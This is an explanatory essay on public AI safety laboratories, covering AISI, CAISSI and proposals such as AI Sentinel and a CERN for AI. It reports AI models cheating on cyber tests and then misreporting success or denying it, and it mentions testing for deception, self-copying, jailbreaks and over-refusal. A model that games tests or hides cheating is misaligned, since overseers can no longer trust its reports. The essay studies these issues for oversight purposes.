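# A public AI safety laboratory serving several private developers

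## What a public AI safety laboratory is

A public AI safety laboratory is a government or intergovernmental body that does safety research, testing and tool-building for several AI developers that remain independent of one another. These are mostly frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The nearest existing examples are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Larger ones have only been proposed. For instance, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* calls for a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a laboratory that a US agency pays for and an outside contractor runs.

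Writers on the subject divide the work differently, but they all include research, testing and shared tools. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), the founding paper of Britain's AISI, lists evaluations, foundational research and voluntary exchange of information, and treats tools as a product of the research. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) gives the core functions as research, standards and cooperation, all in support of safety evaluations. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written partly by staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, contains the most ambitious early sketch. Its "AI Safety Project" would have its own computing power and engineers, and would get its models through agreements with the leading companies.

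The definition depends as much on the developers being separate companies as on the laboratory's three jobs. Each developer keeps its own models, customers and secrets, and competes with the others. Some of the laboratory's staff therefore handle one firm's most valuable property while their colleagues handle a rival's, and the laboratory has to share findings that would help everyone without revealing trade secrets.

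### Weights, safeguards, alignment and evaluation

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's performance. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and alter it, so developers of the leading commercial models guard them closely. Customers normally send prompts to the company's servers and read the replies. Model access means what an outside tester is allowed to see and do, which can range from sending prompts to holding the weights.

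Safeguards are the training and filters that make a released model refuse or block dangerous requests. If the safeguards work, a commercial chatbot will refuse to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. Its weights may still contain that knowledge, so testers like to examine a model both with and without safeguards.

Alignment research addresses a different problem from safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop malicious users. The AI Security Institute describes it as studying how reliably AI systems behave as intended and how to improve that reliability. An alignment failure can affect a user who makes an innocent request, because the model pursues something other than what the user wanted.

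Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before its developer releases it, while the company can still change the model or hold it back. AISI's founders planned four kinds of tests. The first two would cover misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, and harm to society, such as manipulation and bias. The third would measure the strength of the safeguards. The fourth would cover loss of control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its human operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

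### One model, from arrival to shared tool

Suppose company A has trained a model and plans to release it next month. Under a standing agreement, it gives the laboratory two versions to test, one with the safeguards planned for release and one with none. Real developers frequently do this for the American centre, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The laboratory uses the first version to find out how hard the safeguards are to get past, and the version without them to find out what the model could do for an attacker who succeeded.

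The testers put the stripped model on a practice computer network and tell it to break in and fetch a hidden password. It returns the password on most attempts, but someone reading the logs finds that in a good share of the runs it never broke in. It found the password in a file the testers had left exposed, and reported an ordinary success. The score therefore overstates the model's hacking ability, and the testers have also found a fault in the model.

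This case is invented, but similar faults do occur in models from different companies. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when the testers asked.

To find out why the model cheated, the laboratory's researchers run the task again with an explicit rule against cheating, again without the stray file, and again in a form that has no honest solution. They then repeat these tests on unreleased models from companies B and C, which A could not have done because it has no access to them. If all three models cheat under the same conditions, the cause is probably something their training methods have in common. A's engineers would have had trouble seeing that from inside one company. This is ordinary alignment research, except that it uses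 models that only a body trusted by several competitors can bring together.

Finally, the laboratory writes and publishes a program that flags signs of cheating in the log of a test run. B and C run the program on their own machines to check their own models. Neither sees A's weights, and the laboratory does not have to tell them whose model prompted the work. AISI already distributes software in a similar way. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use Inspect, its open-source framework for running evaluations, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The drawback of sharing is that if A, B and C all rely on one detector, any form of cheating it misses will go unnoticed at all three. If each developer built its own detector, at least one might catch it.

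A still decides whether to release the model. The laboratory reports what it found, and A may fix the fault, postpone the launch or go ahead regardless. A clean result would not have certified the model as safe either. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that AISI would not designate any system as "safe" or be responsible for release decisions, and it conceded that evaluations may fail to find the limits of what a model can do.

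### Where the definition stops

A regulator that licenses models would have approved or refused A's model. AISI's founding paper rules out that role for the institute, and Araujo and colleagues found that the first wave of institutes also lacked regulatory powers. The British position had not changed by October 2026, when the AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. In Ho and colleagues' scheme, a separate international organisation would set standards and might also monitor whether developers and states comply with them.

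A public laboratory becomes a regulator only when its findings can stop a release, so it could have considerable legal power and still be a laboratory. For example, Parliament could improve the laboratory's access by requiring companies to hand over their models for testing, while leaving them free to release whatever they liked afterwards.

A merged project, national or international, builds the models itself. The usual comparison with CERN, the European particle physics centre, can mislead here. Ho and colleagues compare their Safety Project to CERN because it would be large and gather experts in one place, but its models would still come from the companies. They assign the development and distribution of advanced AI to another body, a "Frontier AI Collaborative", while allowing that it would probably do safety research too and could become a leading safety project. A body that did both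 would compete with the firms whose models it wanted to examine, which would give them another reason to withhold their weights.

An industry association is more similar, because its members also stay separate. But rival firms cannot easily share some information, even through an association. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cited competition law and concerns about intellectual property, and offered AISI as a trusted intermediary. It also argued that only governments can run evaluations related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. That argument is persuasive for weapons, where a tester may need to know which steps are hard and may not be free to publish them. It is much less persuasive for tests like the cheating test above, which any competent group could run.

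A private evaluator paid by developers may run the same tests as the laboratory, and may run them well, but if it depends on their fees, it has a reason not to upset them. In 2023 the British government argued for a public tester partly because it would be independent of commercial pressure and partly because there was so little outside testing. Most evaluation of the most advanced systems then took place inside the companies, and nobody outside could verify the results.

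The private market has grown since, but public laboratories and private evaluation firms need not be rivals. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British evaluation firms become trusted providers by supplying common software and helping to set the requirements for certification by the national accreditation service. Under their plan, the public laboratory would develop the methods and private firms would sell much of the routine testing.

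### The British and American institutes

AISI began as the AI Safety Institute under Rishi Sunak's government. Sunak announced it on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a minister's letter to a House of Lords committee. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* records that it opened a week later and made an earlier team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference, according to the Longterm Wiki. AISI was first part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the prime minister divided that department's functions among other departments and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government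 changes* (2026). Its legal position has not changed. It cannot compel a company to share a model, so it relies on companies' goodwill, and only legislation would change that.

CAISSI is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. The US government announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and under President Biden the leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. MeriTalk reported the change under the headline *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, although FedScoop judged that the main role was more or less unchanged. The center took its present name after an executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"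 across the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page.

The American centre also works by voluntary agreement, but its remit fits the definition of a public safety laboratory less closely than AISI's does. Besides testing, its duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include protecting American technologies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to secure US dominance of international standards. A developer from another country might reasonably hesitate to give its model weights to an office with those duties. In November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

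### Four resources in dispute

A public AI safety laboratory depends on others for model access, compute, staff and legal authority. Access is the most easily disrupted. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*), and AISI did not regain access for 17 days. Companies also have their own reasons for caution. Ho and colleagues warn that outside researchers might copy a model's weights, imitate the model by collecting its outputs, or learn enough about its design to build another.

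Compute, the processing power used to train and run models, determines how much a laboratory can do with the access it gets. A laboratory that tests models only through a company's servers can rely on the company for most of the hardware, but one that holds model weights needs machines to run them and security to prevent their theft. AISI reports priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, though these are shared national machines that it does not own.

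Hiring is hard because the developers want the same people and pay them more. AISI had over a hundred technical experts in October 2026, according to the British AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Ho and colleagues ask whether moving such people out of the companies is desirable, since safety research may go best next to the teams that build the models. They suggest joint appointments as a partial answer.

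Narayan promised in the same speech that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", which seems to address the first of these problems. But a British law requiring access might have left OpenAI and Anthropic with opposite instructions from two governments. Both companies are American, and the American government had asked them to withhold the models that AISI missed in September.

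## The main proposals, national and international

The first detailed plans for a public safety laboratory appeared in 2023, before Britain or the United States had a testing institute. Later plans could build on the two institutes or criticize them. Nearly all the writers believe that developers, left to themselves, will do too little safety research or the wrong kind. They disagree about why, which explains much of the difference between their designs. Some object that companies report on themselves, so they want the government to have its own testers, while others think the companies are all training the wrong kind of model, so they want someone to train a different kind, which costs far more.

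### National designs

In 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank, called for a new national laboratory, provisionally called AI Sentinel. Its staff would look for ways to examine and contain advanced models, and would keep some of their tests secret so that developers could not train future models on them. They would also advise Britain and its partners on how close the technology was to superintelligence, and might help to coordinate a slowdown. Part of the money would go to kinds of AI that are easier to interpret and control. The institute thought companies would neglect these because large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were easier to sell.

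The institute's main argument was that a regulator would have to do research to know what to regulate. No theory yet predicts what a model will be able to do, and researchers keep finding new abilities in models already in use. Sentinel would supply the expertise for a British regulator and, within five years, for an international one. At first companies would pledge to hand over their code and other details of their models. Later, if enough countries agreed, the law might require this, and companies might have to put powerful models through Sentinel's tests before selling them to governments.

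By the end of that year Britain had something like Sentinel in AISI, though without the link to a regulator.

Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation in May 2023, would have put the US government in much closer control. Officials from the Department of Energy, or from a civilian agency such as NIST, would oversee a joint venture that the leading companies would have to join. The companies could keep making products from existing models. To train a model somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, they would have to disclose their plans in confidence, accept outside audits and keep the weights private. The largest and riskiest training runs could take place only in government data centres with no connection to outside networks. Academic researchers would also get access to large models, so that more people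 could study how they work inside.

Hammond based the case for a public laboratory on experiments that companies have no commercial reason to fund, such as training a model to behave badly in order to study it, or training an inefficient one because its workings are easier to read. Hammond also wanted the government to train models far more powerful than any company could justify commercially, so that researchers would encounter dangerous abilities years before they appeared in commercial models. Such a training run could itself create something uncontrollable, but Hammond accepted that risk, preferring to make the discovery under controlled conditions.

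Hammond's argument that a government project could outspend the companies is weaker now than when he made it. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, and thought that several billion dollars would take the government well past the companies. In early 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced a venture to invest $100 billion in American data centres, according to *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). The argument about unprofitable experiments does not depend on outspending anyone, and a much smaller laboratory could act on it. The US government set up its voluntary testing centre instead of building Hammond's project.

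The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, has published two plans that build on the centre. One, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would enlarge it within the Commerce Department under the name CAISI+. It would test models for dangerous capabilities and for tendencies such as deception or power-seeking, do and fund research on alignment and control, and have a new emergency service. The director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to put warnings into the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, and to call urgent meetings of senior National Security Council officials.

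The Federation argues that companies' self-reports and occasional consultations with industry cannot do this job when national security is at stake. That seems right at least for emergencies, when a president would want advice from people who had tested the model and had no financial interest in it. The Federation also argues that the industry would benefit, because one AI disaster could damage the whole sector as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power.

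CAISI+ would get the models it tests through the centre's existing voluntary agreements, with an added procedure for emergencies. Some tests would require the models' weights, which would have to be stored very securely. The Federation wanted everything working by early 2027, which looks unachievable for a centre that still had no permanent leader in November 2026.

The other plan is the National AI Laboratory, a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) that the Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor. The Federation faults the government as much as the companies. Federal pay and hiring rules make it hard for the department to recruit good researchers, and the existing federal laboratories have other work. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University serves the Defense Department, Commerce's own FFRDC deals with cybersecurity,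 and Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley concentrate on using AI for scientific discovery. Companies study some of the same questions the proposed laboratory would, but the Federation wants the government to have its own experts who can act in the public interest.

The laboratory, which is still only a proposal, would develop ways to measure what models can do, turn these into standards, and look for security weaknesses in American and foreign models. Its staff would mostly experiment on models that others had already trained, though they might build small ones. An enlarged CAISI would supervise it, so the Federation's two plans fit together. The laboratory would also help determine whether a model is capable enough to warrant export controls. Developers might therefore hesitate to show it an unreleased model, because its findings could keep that model from foreign customers.

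### International designs

Ho and colleagues defend their AI Safety Project with a standard argument about public goods. Safety research helps everyone, including those who did not fund it, so each company or country has a reason to let others pay. A joint project would collect contributions from all of them. Its international standing might also attract scientists who would otherwise work on something else.

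They expected the American and British governments to take the lead, along with the companies and civil society groups, because other countries worried less about AI risk. Broader membership would come later, so that developers around the world would recognise and use the findings. The project would publish what it learned about safety. Inventions with commercial value could belong to the members jointly or be licensed to them cheaply, which would give governments another reason to join.

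By 2024 the governments of Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada had set up national AI safety institutes, and the institutes were starting to sign cooperation agreements with one another, according to Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs.

People have since used the phrase "CERN for AI" for plans that have little in common. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes four versions. One would lend computers to any large AI project, another would train frontier models, and a third would apply AI to public purposes such as clean energy and medical research. The fourth, a "CERN for AI Safety", would work on understanding and controlling AI systems. Several countries would jointly fund a large computing cluster for it, as they fund CERN's accelerators. Public money would give the project different incentives from a company's.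 The paper gives few other details about this version and does not specify where its models would come from.

The Chatham House essay gives a more detailed proposal for a CERN for AI. It would have data centres, staff to manage relations with companies and governments, and privileged access to the companies' latest models and training data, so that researchers could compare models from different companies. The laboratory would also produce things that a company may have little reason to pay for, such as tests of model robustness, tools for auditors, and data for detecting harmful bias.

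The essay assesses the idea more than it promotes it, and gives about as much space to the obstacles as to the benefits. One obstacle is specific to AI. The safety of an AI system depends partly on who uses it and for what, whereas CERN can do physics without settling questions of value. Some harms appear only after a company puts a model to a particular use, and a central laboratory might never see them.

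In *A Joint International AI Lab*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) look to Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists handle the deadliest pathogens, for lessons in running a joint facility for highly advanced AI. They consider how to prevent leaks of sensitive research and what the laboratory should do if it finds a threat to global security. They weigh the joint laboratory against a national "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The comparison suggests that scientists at the joint laboratory would create advanced AI as well as study it.

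The most expensive plan is a European one, set out in two reports by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, made the case for it in 2024, and Petropoulos and colleagues added a detailed institutional design the next year. Juijn and colleagues argue against leaving safety to the companies partly because they think the companies mostly copy one another and take the easiest route. If so, several developers could make the same mistake at once because they rely on the same assumption. The 2024 report therefore proposes that a public institution pursue three to ten neglected approaches in parallel. One of these would try to build systems with mathematical guarantees about what they cannot do.

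Petropoulos and colleagues would reserve at least a quarter of their proposed institution's resources for foundational research. The rest would go to scaling up promising systems, to applications and to hardware. They want the institution to improve Europe's competitiveness from the start and eventually to be able to push the frontier of AI. The first members would be the countries of the European Union and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

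One small part of the European plan resembles a public safety laboratory as defined here. Juijn and colleagues call it the RAID unit, for risk assessment, information sharing and disclosure. It would collect reports of AI dangers from companies and other outsiders, assess them with its own tests and warn the governments concerned. It would be independent of regulators, because a company has less reason to report a problem to a body that can punish it.

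Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, first promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024. The Commission responded with RAISE, the Resource for Artificial Intelligence Science in Europe, which is spread across the continent and has no central site like CERN's, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. RAISE started in November 2025 with €107 million to help scientists use AI in fields such as cancer treatment and disaster forecasting, according to Jones (2025), in *Europe funds AI science institute to close gap with US and China*. Max Reddel, who co-wrote the European plan, complained in the Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* that the Commission was trying to do too many things at once. He argued that it should choose between giving academics computing power, setting up an agency for high-risk research and creating a true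 frontier laboratory.

The Commission then moved towards building models. France, Germany and the Commission planned to launch a European Frontier AI Initiative in early 2026, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*. In February the Commission opened a competition that will fund one project to train a frontier model, which it announced in *Turning strategy into action* (2026). It also invited developers and investors to join an expert forum, whose first meeting was set for April. Its *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* gives the initiative's aims as competitiveness, sovereignty and security in trustworthy frontier AI. These steps follow the think tank's case for European models much more closely than its case for a unit that would serve everyone's developers.

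### Which laboratories would compete with the developers

Hammond's project and the European laboratory would train frontier models, and the joint laboratory proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues might too. The others would study models that companies had trained. Sentinel does not fit neatly into either group, because its search for more controllable kinds of AI could have produced a rival product if one had worked at scale.

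| Proposal | Host | Main job | Source of model access | Do developers stay separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Sentinel | British government, with allies invited to join | Testing, control research and advice to regulators | Companies' pledges, later perhaps law | Yes |
| Manhattan Project for AI Safety | US Department of Energy or another civilian agency | Safety research and very large training runs | Compulsion, and models it trains itself | Partly; they would share a plan for the riskiest work |
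| CAISI+ | US Commerce Department | Testing, emergency warnings and research | Voluntary agreements, perhaps new law | Yes |
| National AI Laboratory | Outside contractor for the US Commerce Department | Measurement, standards and security research | Models already trained, in cooperation with industry | Yes |
| AI Safety Project | International partnership, not necessarily of governments | Technical safety research | Agreements with leading developers | Yes |
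| CERN for AI Safety | Group of states | Research on understanding and controlling AI | Left open | Probably |
| Chatham House's CERN for AI | Intergovernmental body | Safety research, comparison of models and shared tools | Privileged access from companies, perhaps with legal backing | Yes |
| Joint international AI lab | Group of states | Contained work on highly advanced AI | Unclear | Unclear |
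| European CERN for AI | EU body with some outside members | Building trustworthy frontier models | Mostly its own models | Yes, with a new public rival |

Chatham House points out that a laboratory without leading models of its own has to rely on what companies choose to tell it, and learns of safety problems late even when companies publish them. Good researchers may not want to work under those conditions. A laboratory that trains its own models can examine every stage of training, and no company can withdraw its permission. But it learns mainly about its own models, and if the companies train theirs differently, as the European plan assumes, some of the findings will not carry over.

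The two plans would create different amounts of competition with private developers. Hammond's largest training runs would have had no obvious commercial value, so they would have posed little threat to companies. The government would also have trained models for its own offices, and companies might have lost a customer as a result. The European laboratory would go further and earn money by licensing its technology. This would put its RAID unit in a difficult position, because the unit would be independent of the regulators but part of an institution that builds competing models. A company reporting a flaw could reasonably worry about who else at the laboratory would read the report. If the laboratory wants outside developers to share secrets, it would also need to separate the unit from the staff who build its models.

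Several plans go further and would pool development itself instead of creating a laboratory that serves separate developers. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a "CERN for AI" that would combine the resources of many countries and companies in a single civilian effort. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes giving one international facility a monopoly on advanced AI and placing a moratorium on development everywhere else. Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose that a group of "AI bridge powers" build frontier models together to protect their sovereignty.

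### National or international

CERN exists because large accelerators cost more than any one member wanted to pay. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* applies the same reasoning to the computers that train frontier models, but it is much weaker for a laboratory that does not train them. Even at the top of the Federation of American Scientists' estimates, CAISI+ would cost less than $1 billion to set up and run for three years, compared with €30–35 billion for the European laboratory. A rich country can pay for a testing laboratory by itself. The argument for sharing one is stronger for countries that cannot, and Chatham House hopes a common laboratory would bring in their researchers.

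The argument from legitimacy also depends on what the laboratory does. According to the same paper on computing power, private companies face a legitimacy problem when their decisions could affect all of humanity, and an international body with accountable members from every region would face less of one. A laboratory that only researches and tests makes no such decisions. But people must still believe its results, and an office with a national agenda, such as CAISSI, would struggle to convince a Chinese developer.

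But broad membership makes secrets harder to keep. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that joint safety research could spread dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, and that leading companies could leave safety to the joint project and do less of it themselves. Like Ho and colleagues, it recommends precautions that include careful limits on membership. However, any country that the founders exclude has less reason to accept the results, and none of the international plans resolves this conflict. Petropoulos and colleagues would reduce it with tiers of membership that protect sensitive technology, but outer members would then have to take some of the most important findings on trust.

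How much leaks of knowledge between countries matter depends on one's view of the race between them. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, regard a race between the United States and China as misguided and want the two governments to back one leading laboratory together. If neither side is trying to get ahead, such leaks matter less. For a government that is trying to get ahead, or that fears terrorists more than rivals, a leak is as serious as ever. National governments would probably have to run some tests themselves in any case. The Federation of American Scientists mentions tests that involve nuclear weapons design, which a government is unlikely to show to a multinational staff.

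National bodies are also quicker to set up. AISI opened a week after it was announced. RAISE launched sixteen months after von der Leyen's promise, even though the European Union already had institutions and a research budget. A worldwide body would start with less, and Chatham House thinks founding one is harder now than it was after the Second World War, because most leading AI companies are American or Chinese.

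A joint laboratory might give rival states some assurance that none of them is secretly running a project of the same size, which a national laboratory cannot do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that members raise their contributions step by step, each waiting to see what the others do. As the sums grow, each member is less likely to have enough left over for a secret project on that scale. This could calm an arms race, but only if the joint laboratory trains frontier models, because a testing centre's budget is too small to reveal anything about what a state is doing elsewhere.

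International status would not secure the supply of models either. Chatham House argues that CERN is better protected from political pressure than any national laboratory because its founding treaty provides legal immunities and direct contributions from governments. A similar treaty would help an AI laboratory with money and staff, but it would not have protected the laboratory against the White House's reported request in September 2026 to withhold models. An international laboratory in Geneva would have depended on the same American companies and government, unless the United States had joined and promised by treaty to allow the laboratory to receive the models.

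For a laboratory confined to research, testing and tools, it therefore seems better to start nationally and bring in other countries later. The Tony Blair Institute recommended this order for Sentinel. It proposed that Britain launch Sentinel at once, invite allies to join without charging them a premium, and promise not to use membership as a bargaining chip. The institute thought Britain and Switzerland had been treated that way over Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme. Hammond gave a historical reason for the same order, noting that the idea of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) goes back to a 1946 American report that grew out of the Manhattan Project.

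Countries can also share only part of the work. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a joint report with several other research groups, begins by noting that global cooperation is often costly and that not every AI issue needs it. Countries can share test methods and software fairly easily, as they already do with AISI's Inspect, but model weights and weapons data are much harder to share.

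### Inspectors instead of researchers

Some campaigners for international limits on AI regard a shared laboratory as a distraction. They think the world lacks enforcement and political will much more than it lacks research. They want governments to agree on red lines, meaning things that no developer may build or do, and then to set up a body like the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are keeping their promises. They argue that a new laboratory would leave the companies' incentives unchanged, and that politicians might find it an attractive substitute for a ban. They also say that governments can reach an agreement before settling the technical details, just as the European Union passed its AI Act before defining every threshold in it.

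Chatham House suggests that a CERN for AI could prove too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary, and that the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change might be a better model.

The main reply is that inspectors would lack reliable methods. A nuclear inspector can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but no comparable instrument shows whether a model will deceive its operators. Ho and colleagues add that inspectors would have trouble knowing which systems to inspect, because a model at the frontier one year is outdated and widely available the next. Governments might try to enforce limits through hardware, for example with chips that stop working when a licence expires, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes such mechanisms as highly speculative and their robustness as unproven. Frazier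 (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, concludes that regulation should give way to research at this early stage, and that an international research body has the best chance of detecting the risks.

Frazier's conclusion goes too far, because inspectors could do some useful work with existing methods. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in large data centres, which are hard to hide, so inspectors could look for training runs bigger than an agreement allowed. They would not need a science of AI behaviour to do this, although it will get harder as better chips and algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. But to check whether a model had crossed a red line on capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, inspectors would need the kind of test that a safety laboratory develops.

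An inspectorate would therefore need a laboratory, either its own or someone else's. The objection applies most strongly to a laboratory whose main purpose is to catch up with American companies, since one more frontier model would do little to help an inspector. It applies much less to Sentinel, which would have supplied a regulator with methods. However, a laboratory that worked for inspectors might lose some of what companies now tell it voluntarily. The designers of the RAID unit kept it separate from regulators so that companies would report problems freely.

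## Deciding which safety work to pool

Developers already do much of their own safety work, so a public safety laboratory has to be selective about what it adds. It can ask whether a developer would do a task anyway, and whether the task needs something that only a public body has. Government staff, for example, can use classified knowledge, and rival companies may show unreleased models to a laboratory that competes with none of them. Outsiders also have more reason to believe the laboratory's findings because it has no stake in whether a model sells.

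If developers would do a task anyway and any competent group could do it, the laboratory should leave it to the developers. If developers would neglect the task but a university could do it, a grant is enough. The laboratory should do the work itself when the task requires neutrality, secret information or access to several companies' models, even if developers already do some version of it.

Developers' answers to the first question are unreliable, and their past spending is better evidence. A company that wants free research may say it could never justify the expense, and one that wants to keep outsiders away may say it is already handling the problem.

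### Why developers leave some work undone

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that companies may spend too little on safety because each can leave the cost to others. Ho and colleagues make the same argument.

Suppose a tool for detecting deception in AI models costs $30 million to build and is worth $10 million to each of five developers. A developer that built it alone would lose $20 million, so none would build it. But the tool is worth $50 million to the five together, $20 million more than it costs. A public laboratory could build it and give it to all of them.

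The developers could also split the cost. Each would pay $6 million and come out $4 million ahead. But a developer that refused to pay might get the tool anyway. If the other four went ahead, each would pay $7.5 million and come out only $2.5 million ahead, while the one that refused would gain the full $10 million. If two refused, the remaining three would only break even, so they would have no reason to pay.

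The argument is weaker when the builder can control who uses the tool. Blomquist and colleagues use the economists' term "club good" for something that many people can use at once but that its owner can withhold. One developer could build the tool for $30 million and license it to the other four for $6 million each. The builder would get $24 million in fees and a tool worth $10 million to it, which is $4 million more than the tool cost. The rivals would have to trust software written by a competitor, which might be the harder part. Nobody can charge for a research finding once it is public, so the case for public money is stronger for knowledge than for software.

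A large developer might also find the tool valuable enough to build alone. If the $30 million tool were worth $35 million to one company, that company would build it whatever the others did, and a laboratory that built it first would only save the company the $30 million.

These figures leave out the public, which also benefits when AI systems fail less often. A government could therefore reasonably pay for a tool worth less than $30 million to the developers. Doing so would also subsidize some very rich companies, so the government might want them to contribute.

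Companies do pool some money through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members in late 2025 as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page puts the fund at a little over $10 million since October 2023, some of it from charitable foundations. That would pay for about a third of the invented tool. We would expect a sum this small if the free-riding argument were right, but it doesn't prove the argument, because the same companies also pay for their own safety research and may prefer to keep it in-house.

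### Applying the test

Developers will pay for some weapons-related testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that the AI Safety Fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed to help find out whether a model could enable someone to do dangerous virology work. A public laboratory has little reason to duplicate tests that specialists can write from open knowledge.

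The laboratory should write the tests that depend on classified facts, such as the details of nuclear weapons design, because companies cannot. A developer that learns only that its model failed a secret test can block the whole subject, but it cannot check whether the block works, so the laboratory would have to retest the model after each fix. Companies also have no test of their own to catch what the secret one misses, so any second opinion would have to come from another team inside government or from an ally.

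In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025), in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, reports that both companies switched off some external filters that would have interfered with the tests. In tests of whether models make up facts, Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more of them wrong. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including drug synthesis, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

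So rivals will sometimes do this without a government. The exercise was useful to OpenAI, which found that some of Anthropic's tests covered situations OpenAI had not prioritized, such as whistleblowing. But it involved only two companies and tested models that were already on sale. Finding a serious flaw would have been much more useful before release.

The comparison was also uneven. For one group of tests, OpenAI's testers developed a series of prompts that could trick particular OpenAI models into breaking their instructions, then gave Claude the same prompts. Claude did well, which OpenAI said it had expected because the attacks were designed for its own models. A fair comparison would give testers the same time and access to attack each model afresh. Neither company could easily arrange that, since each knows its own models far better than its rival's. Comparing models is one of the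 best uses of a public laboratory because it could have equal access to both companies' models and would have no product to promote with the results.

Developers release some evaluation tools unprompted. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test situations for other models. In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a scale for rating jailbreaks (repeatable ways of getting past a model's safeguards) that unlock help with cyberattacks. The scale, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to find and to use. The Forum had not yet tested whether different assessors would give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

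Companies therefore have their own reasons to build tools, and most tools don't involve confidential information. The laboratory's best contribution is probably routine software that lets everyone run tests the same way, like AISI's Inspect. After its exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI concluded that more standardized software would make the next exchange easier, and said the British and American institutes would be particularly useful for this.

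Pooling test questions and graders is riskier than pooling the software that runs the tests. Five developers can use the same program and still ask different questions and grade the answers differently. If they also share the questions and the automatic grader, one bad question or grading error affects all five. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes.

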